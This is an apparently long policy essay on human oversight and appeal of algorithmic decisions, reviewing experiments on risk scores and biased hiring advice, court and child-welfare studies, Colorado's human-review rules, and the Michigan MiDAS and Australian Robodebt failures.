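Second, the rules let the agency and the developer blame a bad decision on the official who approved it, even though they chose the tool, the official's workload and the information on the screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

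Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could proceed. The agency could not rely on officials as a safeguard without showing that they catch the algorithm's errors.

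This argument is strongest against rules that merely require someone to approve each output, and weaker against monitoring by people who have good data and the authority to act. Amsterdam's officials, for example, were able to shelve Smart Check after looking at its overall results, without having to spot errors in individual cases.

### Replies and the conditions for effective oversight

One reply to Green is that overseers often fail because their jobs are badly designed. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the system's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades.

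The workshop participants wanted to have clear responsibilities, understand how the system reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to research on job design, which finds that people work better when their tasks are stimulating and manageable and give them some control. But the workshops did not show that a better interface leads overseers to catch more errors. Some participants also liked focusing on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not the ones where a system most needs checking.

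Job design can at least remove obvious reasons to agree with the computer. If rejecting an output requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, a busy officer will tend to accept it. Requiring a short reason for both would make the effort more equal. Managers can also limit the number of cases per day, stop ranking staff by speed, and let officers decide some cases without the system so that they keep up their skills. They should train officers with real examples of the system's mistakes and tell them afterwards which of their overrides were right.

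Others defend human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. A person can take responsibility for a decision and hear facts that the software cannot record. These benefits are real but depend on the same conditions. An officer with 15 seconds per case cannot listen to anyone, and taking responsibility means little if the officer had no realistic chance of noticing a mistake.

Another objection is that Green's standard might block useful tools. If an agency cannot prove that oversight works, it may go back to unaided officials who make more mistakes than the software did. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the system with human oversight, the system without it, and the process it would replace. Under Green's proposal, the agency could include this comparison in its justification. Public approval suits government agencies better than private employers, but a regulator could demand similar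 evidence from companies.

An agency can collect much of the evidence on whether oversight works by giving overseers past cases with known outcomes and measuring how many right and wrong outputs they overturn. The share of wrong outputs in the test should match the share in real work. Overseers who find an error in every second case will stay alert, so their results would exaggerate how well they perform when only one case in 100 is wrong. Hiding a few test cases among the real ones would also show whether overseers keep checking months after training.

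## What happens when people check algorithmic recommendations

Researchers have tested how people use algorithmic advice in laboratories, where the right answers are known, and in courts and offices, where they usually aren't. They measure whether advice makes people's decisions more accurate and whether it widens or narrows the gaps between groups. Advice can improve accuracy or narrow the gaps without doing both.

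### Predicting risk with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each one's risk from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen group also saw a score from a model that was about as accurate as the tools US courts use. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what each had done.

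Participants earned more money for better predictions, according to this formula:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 20% risk scores 0.96 if the defendant complies and 0.36 if they don't.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
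| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score made participants more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw it outperformed it. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been for the defendants they saw, and those who felt more confident in their own performance tended to do worse.

The gain in accuracy was about the same for Black and white defendants, but participants used the score differently for the two groups. Green and Chen measured the score's influence on a scale from 0, where participants ignored it, to 1, where they adopted it. When the score was higher than the predictions participants made without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both. Participants also predicted a higher risk than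 the score did in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% about white defendants.

Some of this difference probably arose because participants counted the same facts twice. They raised their predictions for people with many previous arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account and which were more common among the Black defendants. The effect on predictions was small. When the score pointed upwards, it raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants.

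### Explanations, feedback and deciding first

Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether a different presentation would help. They had 1,156 people predict the behaviour of defendants and 732 predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases. The table shows average rewards, calculated as before.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
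|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score shown, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Own prediction first, then the score and a second prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Another group saw the score with an explanation of which features had raised or lowered it, but they were no more accurate than those who saw the score alone. With the explanation, people assessing borrowers relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but those assessing defendants relied more on it when it was less accurate.

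Telling participants the true outcome after each case made their predictions less accurate. Each outcome was either yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began to make extreme predictions, such as a 0% risk. But a predicted risk of 30% is not necessarily wrong if the defendant causes no trouble.

Making people commit to a prediction before they saw the score was the most successful method and produced the smallest racial differences. The racial gap in the score's influence when it pointed upwards fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Participants' first predictions were better than those of people who never saw a score, which suggests that participants learned from the scores in earlier cases.

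Participants may mainly have learned how common the outcomes were. In the cases they saw, 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of release and 26% of borrowers defaulted. Someone who answered 30% every time would have had an average accuracy of 0.781 for the defendants and 0.806 for the borrowers, slightly higher than people who were simply shown the score. Improved average accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people got better at telling risky cases from safe ones.

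Both experiments paid members of the public a few dollars to make predictions rather than decisions. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better decision, because a judge must also consider a defendant's liberty. According to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk about this research, seeing risk scores made participants more averse to risk. A judge affected in the same way might jail more people even with more accurate information.

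### Overseers given biased advice

The largest experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that person had worked well or repaid more. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

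One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system's advice might lead them to discriminate.

This warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could overrule the fair system to choose them.

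In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed algorithmic advice in 55% of cases. Someone choosing at random between two applicants would agree with a clear recommendation half the time, so this figure doesn't show blind obedience. Participants had a financial reason to use the discriminatory system, because it was more accurate on the researchers' data (about 92%, versus 85% for the fair one). In later interviews, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Many employers create a similar conflict when they judge recruiters only by results.

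*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect. In this online experiment, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified, and their names and community group memberships signalled whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

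The candidates' equal qualifications probably made the advice more influential, because nothing in a résumé contradicted it. Participants who followed a recommendation still chose a good candidate, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy. But it shows that a biased system can create a gap that the people overseeing it would not have produced on their own. Testing participants beforehand for unconscious associations between race and status helped a little, making them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes.

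### Recruiters who check a recommended list

People can also correct a biased system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 candidate recommendations, which they can check or skip. The recruiters do not see names, photographs or gender.

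The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They compared the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted with the share of men. To assess the software on its own, they calculated what would have happened if it had automatically contacted its top candidates.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
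| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates from the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the software's list chose a more equal group from it than the software would have contacted, and then found a still more equal group themselves. When recruiters skipped the recommendations, the ratio rose as they looked more closely, from 0.69 for the candidates they saw in search results to 0.81 for those they contacted.

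Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to check the software's recommendations, and they may have done so for vacancies that were already easier to fill equally. The software's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked them and, judging by the overall average, about 0.68 for the others. That difference of 0.03 is most of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

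The evidence that the recruiters improved on the software is stronger, but the ratio compares all women and men in the database, not equally qualified ones. Jobindex, which employs Kaya, also doesn't know who was hired, so nobody can say whether the lists became more accurate.

Giving people a balanced list does not always help either. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2019 experiment in which software gave people lists with equal numbers of men and women. The final choices became less biased in some professions, but not in those where the people choosing had strong preferences.

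### A chart of the system's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people a chart of how biased a system was, which ethnic group it disadvantaged and which features contributed, whereas explanations usually describe why a system made a recommendation. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or refuse parole. The profiles were based on the COMPAS data and had equal reoffending rates for each group.

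Every participant worked without recommendations, with recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart, in varying order. The researchers simulated the recommendations so that exactly half were right. They calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
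| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance may be a simpler explanation for the smaller gaps that Daish and colleagues attribute to the charts reducing bias. The last row of the table shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. With only four decisions about each group, one lucky guess changes a person's accuracy for that group by 25 points, so large gaps are common. With 16 decisions per group, luck mostly evens out. The measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink in the same way.

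The researchers say a simulation before the study showed that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition. The experiment does show that the charts had drawbacks. Participants found the system significantly harder to use with them, and about 40% misidentified which group the bias disadvantaged.

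### Judges before and after risk scores

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision since 2011. The tool recommended releasing 90% of defendants immediately without requiring money for bail. Green and Chen describe research showing that the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level.

Researchers disagree about the effect on racial gaps. Megan Stevenson (2018) found no effect after allowing for different trends across the state, while Alex Albright (2019) found that the gaps grew. They grew partly because judges in counties with more white residents changed their practice more, which widens the statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. But Albright also found that judges were more likely to reject a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant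 who was Black than for a similar white one. Both researchers compared decisions before and after the law, so other changes at the time could have affected their results.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk tools in courts. In Virginia, a tool recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Its influence on judges declined over time, and when they departed from its advice, they tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that risk tools were associated with somewhat fewer people in jail and slightly less reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

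The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai and colleagues first reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge in some cases received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts such as age and earlier convictions, and in others did not. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two sets should otherwise be similar.

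According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who received the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive it. This was also true for men and women separately, and for each racial group. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the score influenced judges, who may often have reached the same decision without it.

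The trial covered 1,891 cases. If half were in each group and 30% of defendants had the outcome, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 4 percentage points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one, especially within a single racial group.

The tool may have been of little use to these judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same trial and estimated that relying on the score alone would have led to more mistakes than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it. If so, following the score more closely could have made the judges' decisions worse.

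A better tool might improve bail decisions more. In a 2018 simulation based on past decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine learning model could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. The model could also narrow racial gaps. But these estimates assume that its recommendations would take effect, which did not happen in Kentucky.

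### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The clearest example of people catching a system's mistakes on the job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has used the family's public records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home.

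For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some inputs and display incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later compared these with the scores that staff should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history themselves.

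Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same office over four years. If the county had followed the software alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the staff's decisions, the difference was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they considered the whole situation and tried to make up for factors the software could not take into account.

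This is good evidence that the staff reduced the gap the software would have caused, but it does not show that they were fairer with the software than without it. It is also uncertain whether they made better decisions, because the effect on accuracy was mixed and accuracy is hard to define here. The software predicts removal from home, which depends on the county's later decisions as well as on the danger to the child.

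### When a person and a system beat either alone

People who get advice from an algorithm can make better decisions than they would alone, but worse ones than the algorithm would. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

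The result depended on whether people or the system performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54 standard deviations. People who are better at a task may also be better at recognising when the advice is wrong. Combinations lost accuracy when making decisions and did better when creating something, such as a text or an image. Explanations made no significant difference.

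Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, which measure performance, not gaps between groups. The averages fit Green and Chen's results well, since the score performed better than the participants and the combination performed somewhere in between. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the staff had information that the software lacked.

Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with their usual resources scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT, and planted errors in half the cases for some of them. Those doctors diagnosed 73% correctly, compared with 85% for doctors who got advice without errors, even though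 both groups had been trained in using AI.

Those models are now old, and diagnosing a patient differs from choosing an employee. But if newer models outperform people at more tasks, the meta-analysis suggests that adding a person to approve each decision will reduce accuracy more often.

### Why some overseers help and others don't

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the overseers knew. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little useful information to add. Allegheny's staff, by contrast, could draw on the phone call. A study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025) supports this explanation. Most of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it, but about one in ten made better ones.

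According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers looked for the reason in case reports. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will cause trouble. Extra information therefore helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter.

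People can also catch an error more easily when it is visible in a single case. A wrong score in Allegheny could contradict what the caller had just said. A recruiter who sees one man recommended over one equally qualified woman has no such clue, because a preference for men shows up only across many decisions. This would explain why the professionals in the European experiment did not resist the discriminatory system even after a warning.

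High stakes can make people more or less likely to follow a recommendation. Green and Chen's participants risked at most eight cents on each prediction. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but few people will notice if they jail a defendant unnecessarily. That could be one reason Kentucky's judges rejected so many recommendations to release people, although the data do not show their motives.

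Workload probably matters too. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio of women to men varied from month to month, though they did not test this directly. The quality of the system can also affect how hard people work. In an experiment on what Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) calls "falling asleep at the wheel", experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality system but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better one.

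The evidence on accountability is the weakest, because none of these studies varied it on its own. Allegheny's staff overruled wrong scores even when they had to justify this to a supervisor and get approval. The bank and personnel staff in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a system. An employer could test such guidance by giving it to a random half of its recruiters, then comparing the two halves on the accuracy of their choices and the gaps between groups.

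## Human review after an unfavourable decision

Human review starts when someone objects to an unfavourable decision. With human oversight, the organisation chooses which outputs a person checks, and that person often has little more information than the system did. Someone who appeals can supply facts the system never had, such as a letter clearing them of an accusation. Staff in Allegheny County caught wrong scores with the help of information the software lacked, so there is good reason to expect more from review than from oversight.

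Reviewers also see a higher share of mistakes when they check only appealed decisions. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 2% of the others do, reviewers receive 58 cases, 40 of them wrong. The overseer in the earlier example, who overturned 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, would correct 16 wrong refusals and overturn about two right ones. If the same overseer checked all 1,000 refusals, they would correct 40 wrong ones but overturn 90 right ones. However, appeals don't help the 60 wrongly refused people who never make one.

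### How an appeal works in Colorado

Colorado's 2026 act gives people a right to "meaningful human review" of an unfavourable decision that an automated system materially influenced, to the extent commercially reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules describe each step of the appeal. The adopted rules keep the draft's deadlines and its ban on automated help, according to Staney.

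Under the draft, the notice of the decision must link directly to a page where the person can ask for their data, correct it or request a review. They must be able to do so at any hour, without opening a new account or paying to prove their identity. The form must let them explain their objection, identify the information they dispute and provide evidence. The deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Where possible, it must suspend the decision in the meantime.

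Someone who only disputes a fact can have it corrected and ask the deployer to repeat the decision with the right data. If the deployer got the data from somebody else and has no documents to support it, the person's word is enough to establish the mistake. The right to correction does not cover scores or predictions, so someone who thinks one of those is wrong needs a review.

The reviewer must, "whenever feasible", be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. They need training in the subject and in the information the system used, and the authority to change the result without pressure or retaliation from managers. No automated decision system may assist them.

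The deployer then has to tell the person the outcome, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons. The reasons must address the person's evidence, not just repeat the system's general logic.

### The tenant with an incomplete record

In the draft's main example, a property company uses software to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income tenants. The software predicts whether each tenant will pay rent, based partly on payments over the previous two years and past lease violations. It predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company decides not to renew her lease.

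The tenant asks for her data and finds violations on her record, with no mention that an investigation cleared her of some of them. She requests a review and sends proof. Running the software again would be useless because its data would still omit the investigation's result, so the reviewer has to read her evidence and consider whether it changes the decision.

The draft lists factors for deciding whether this review is commercially reasonable, such as the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review and the size of the company. The company has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. Under the draft, a review is presumed reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a "basic human need", which includes housing in this example. The company could then avoid the review only by showing that it was technically or financially impossible, or could not change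 the outcome.

In a second version of the example, the tenant's data are correct and show no violations or late payments, so the prediction looks wrong. The reviewer would then examine the software. If it is faulty, the company has to either fix it and repeat the decision or have a person make a new decision from the tenant's evidence.

A review can be very limited. For example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card because her credit score is below the minimum, and the reviewer only has to check that the software worked as intended. This is efficient if the customer suspects a technical fault, but it would not help someone who objects to the minimum.

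### Objections to the draft and the adopted rules

In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the August draft. He argued that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that small firms may not have an independent reviewer. The qualifier "whenever feasible" already addresses much of this objection.

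He also wanted reviewers to be free to use automated tools, because reviews would otherwise be slow and expensive for companies with thousands of unfavourable decisions. The ban on these tools makes sense for a second score or recommendation, which could lead to the same automation bias as the first. It is harder to justify for software that finds the relevant page in a long file. A narrower ban would preserve the reviewer's independent judgement at a lower cost.

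Crenshaw's strongest objection is to the draft's statement that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". He asked the state to add that confirming a decision does not show that the review was meaningless. He is right, since a careful reviewer should confirm correct decisions. He also asked the state to define "basic human need" so that it does not automatically include employment. A definition would help applicants as well as companies.

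The hardest conflict is over how long reviews should take. The Chamber considers it disruptive to suspend a decision for up to 45 days and wants extra time for complex reviews. But a tenant who wins an appeal after moving out, or an applicant who wins after someone else has taken the job, may gain very little. A deployer may already take 30 days to send the notice, so even a person who appeals as soon as it arrives could wait 75 days from the decision. Faster reviews for urgent cases would help more than a longer deadline for all cases.

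Consumer groups considered the rules too weak. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. She was criticising the rules as a whole. For reviews, the most obvious way for deployers to avoid them is the condition of commercial reasonableness, which the attorney general could limit but not remove because it is in the act itself.

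The interim draft of 6 October left the review requirements stricter than the Chamber wanted, as Crenshaw (2026) complained. It also added that if another company holds a person's data, the deployer must name that company within 15 days and explain how the person can exercise their rights there, which could help them prepare an appeal.

A more important change affects who can appeal, because a deployer can now rebut the presumption that a score influenced its decision. Staney describes an example from the adopted rules in which a hiring manager sees each candidate's score but also studies work samples and holds interviews. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of this work, including evidence that the manager had enough time and expertise. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager just hires the first person on a ranked list.

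If the employer succeeds, the act does not cover the decision, so the applicant has no right to a review under it. This rewards employers for deciding carefully from the start, which the act alone did not do. But an applicant cannot easily check the employer's evidence, so the benefit depends on the attorney general asking to see that evidence.

A company whose reviews are merely careless may face little risk at first, even after the pause in enforcement during the xAI lawsuit ends, because the attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

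### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California generally lets businesses choose whether to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Zweifel-Keegan thinks California goes further than Colorado here.

Opt-outs and appeals help different people. An opt-out lets someone avoid the system without having to show that it made a mistake, which suits a person who knows their record is unusual. But they have to act before they know the result, and the alternative process may be slower or no fairer. An appeal lets them see the result first, and it is cheaper for the business because it handles only the cases where someone objects.

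| | California: opt-out | California: appeal | Colorado: review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | Usually before the decision | After it | After it |
| What they get | A different process | A reviewer who can overturn the decision | A reviewer who can overturn the decision |
| Decisions covered | Made without human involvement | Made without human involvement | Materially influenced by a system |
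| Main limit | The business may offer an appeal instead | The business may offer an opt-out instead | Only where commercially reasonable |

California's right to human review has no general condition that the review be commercially reasonable. In Colorado, a small landlord who follows a tenant's score could argue that a review would cost too much, though California would probably exempt that landlord altogether.

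### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A right to appeal did not prevent mass errors in Michigan. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced software called MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with wage records from employers. If the two did not match, the software could accuse the claimant of fraud and decide the case without a human.

Some false accusations arose because MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in March could then appear to have hidden wages that month.

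MiDAS sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them 10 days to reply. It often sent this to an online account that they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not answer, or gave an answer that the software treated as suspicious, it found them guilty of fraud. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, take part of their wages and seize their tax refunds.

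Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the deadline had passed. They had to prove their innocence even though the agency had not proved that they intended to deceive anyone. Some had to do this without being told clearly what they were accused of.

After a lawsuit and public criticism, the agency re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It published the results in 2017.

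| How the agency had decided | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. Even so, the state had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud without adequate grounds. The second row also illustrates the risk of nominal oversight, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

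In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed that victims could sue the state for damages. That year, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, after some victims had waited almost nine years.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income for the whole year. When the person did not provide better information, the software divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights.

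Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and received benefits for the second half. They correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging their earnings over the whole year gives them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000, and the government claims they owe it money.

Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payroll records. The new scheme required the person accused to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes several years old. If they could not, or had moved and never received the letter, the scheme based the debt on the averaged figure. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the government was demanding repayment without evidence that the person owed anything.

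In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from people who had suffered severe distress, and from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

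People could appeal within the department and then to an independent tribunal. But when an appeal starts from a presumption of debt, the person has to rebuild records that the government could have obtained more easily. The rule in Colorado's August draft would have reversed that burden by making a person's word enough when a company has no supporting documents.

### How many people appeal and how many win

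Few people appeal, even when their chances are good. The best figures come from analyses of US health insurance by KFF, a health policy research organisation. They cover all refusals in 2023, whether a person or a computer made them.

| | Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mainly for people over 65): requests to approve treatment in advance | 3.2 million | 11.7% | 81.7%, at least in part |
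| Plans bought through HealthCare.gov: claims for treatment within the insurer's network | 73 million | Under 1% | 44% |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a great deal to lose. The reversal rate of about 82% for Medicare Advantage appeals therefore does not show that 82% of all refusals were wrong. In the example of 1,000 refusals at the start of this section, a perfect reviewer would reverse 40 of 58 appeals, or 69%, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong.

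The Medicare Advantage figures barely narrow down the true error rate. Successful appeals make up 0.117 × 0.817, or 9.6%, of all refusals, and unsuccessful ones 2.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 88.3%. Even if every appeal had the right result, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. Some successful appeals also contained documents missing from the original request, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the information available.

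A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how misleading a reversal rate can be. The plaintiffs alleged that software used to predict how long patients need care after leaving hospital had an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean that less than 0.2% of all refusals were reversed on appeal. The software may have been very inaccurate, but the reversal rate among so few appeals can't establish that. UnitedHealth denied that the software decides what it covers.

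To estimate the error rate, an organisation has to review a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Michigan's 85% is much stronger evidence than an appeal rate because the agency re-examined cases whether or not the person had objected. The sample should also include favourable decisions, since people rarely appeal against errors that benefit them, such as a loan they should not have received.

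### Cost and unequal access

Reviewing appeals usually takes much less time than reviewing every decision. If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants, 3% of them ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the work takes 30 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to review every rejection just as carefully. The workload grows if the system makes more mistakes or explains its decisions badly. This gives the employer a reason to improve the system's accuracy and explanations, but also a reason to make appealing difficult.

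People who are ill, work long hours or do not speak the language well are less likely to appeal. Colorado's draft reduces some of these barriers by requiring plain language, accessible formats and at least two ways to submit a request. It does not provide a lawyer or help with collecting evidence.

Unequal access to human review can create a gap between groups even if the original system treated them alike. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. If 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second appeal, and all of them win, 70 people in the first group and 90 in the second remain wrongly refused. An organisation should check who appeals as well as who wins. If refused people in one group rarely appeal, the organisation could contact some of them or review a sample of their cases without waiting for a request.

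### When appeals reveal a systematic fault

Successful appeals can reveal a fault that affects many people, if someone looks for a common cause. If 30 tenants win because their records didn't show that they had been cleared, the company should check every tenant's record for the same omission. Correcting only those 30 records would leave any other affected tenants with the consequences of a known fault.

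Australia's government received such a warning in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. He and other members of the tribunal set aside further debts for similar reasons. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government neither appealed against them nor applied their reasoning to other people. It continued the scheme for more than two years, until Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded that it was unlawful.

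Colorado's August draft requires deployers to record who carried out each review, the evidence available and the reasons for the result. Crenshaw wants to reduce these records because they could be used against companies in court. But a company or regulator would need the same records to find a repeated mistake. The draft's review rule does not require anyone to analyse the records together, or to reopen similar cases when the same objection keeps succeeding. If it did, one person's appeal could also help people who had not appealed.

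Appeals are a poor way to reveal bias between groups, because such bias shows up only across many decisions. If a hiring tool's cut-off excludes far more women than men, a reviewer who checks only whether the software worked as intended will confirm every rejection, even if every rejected woman appeals.
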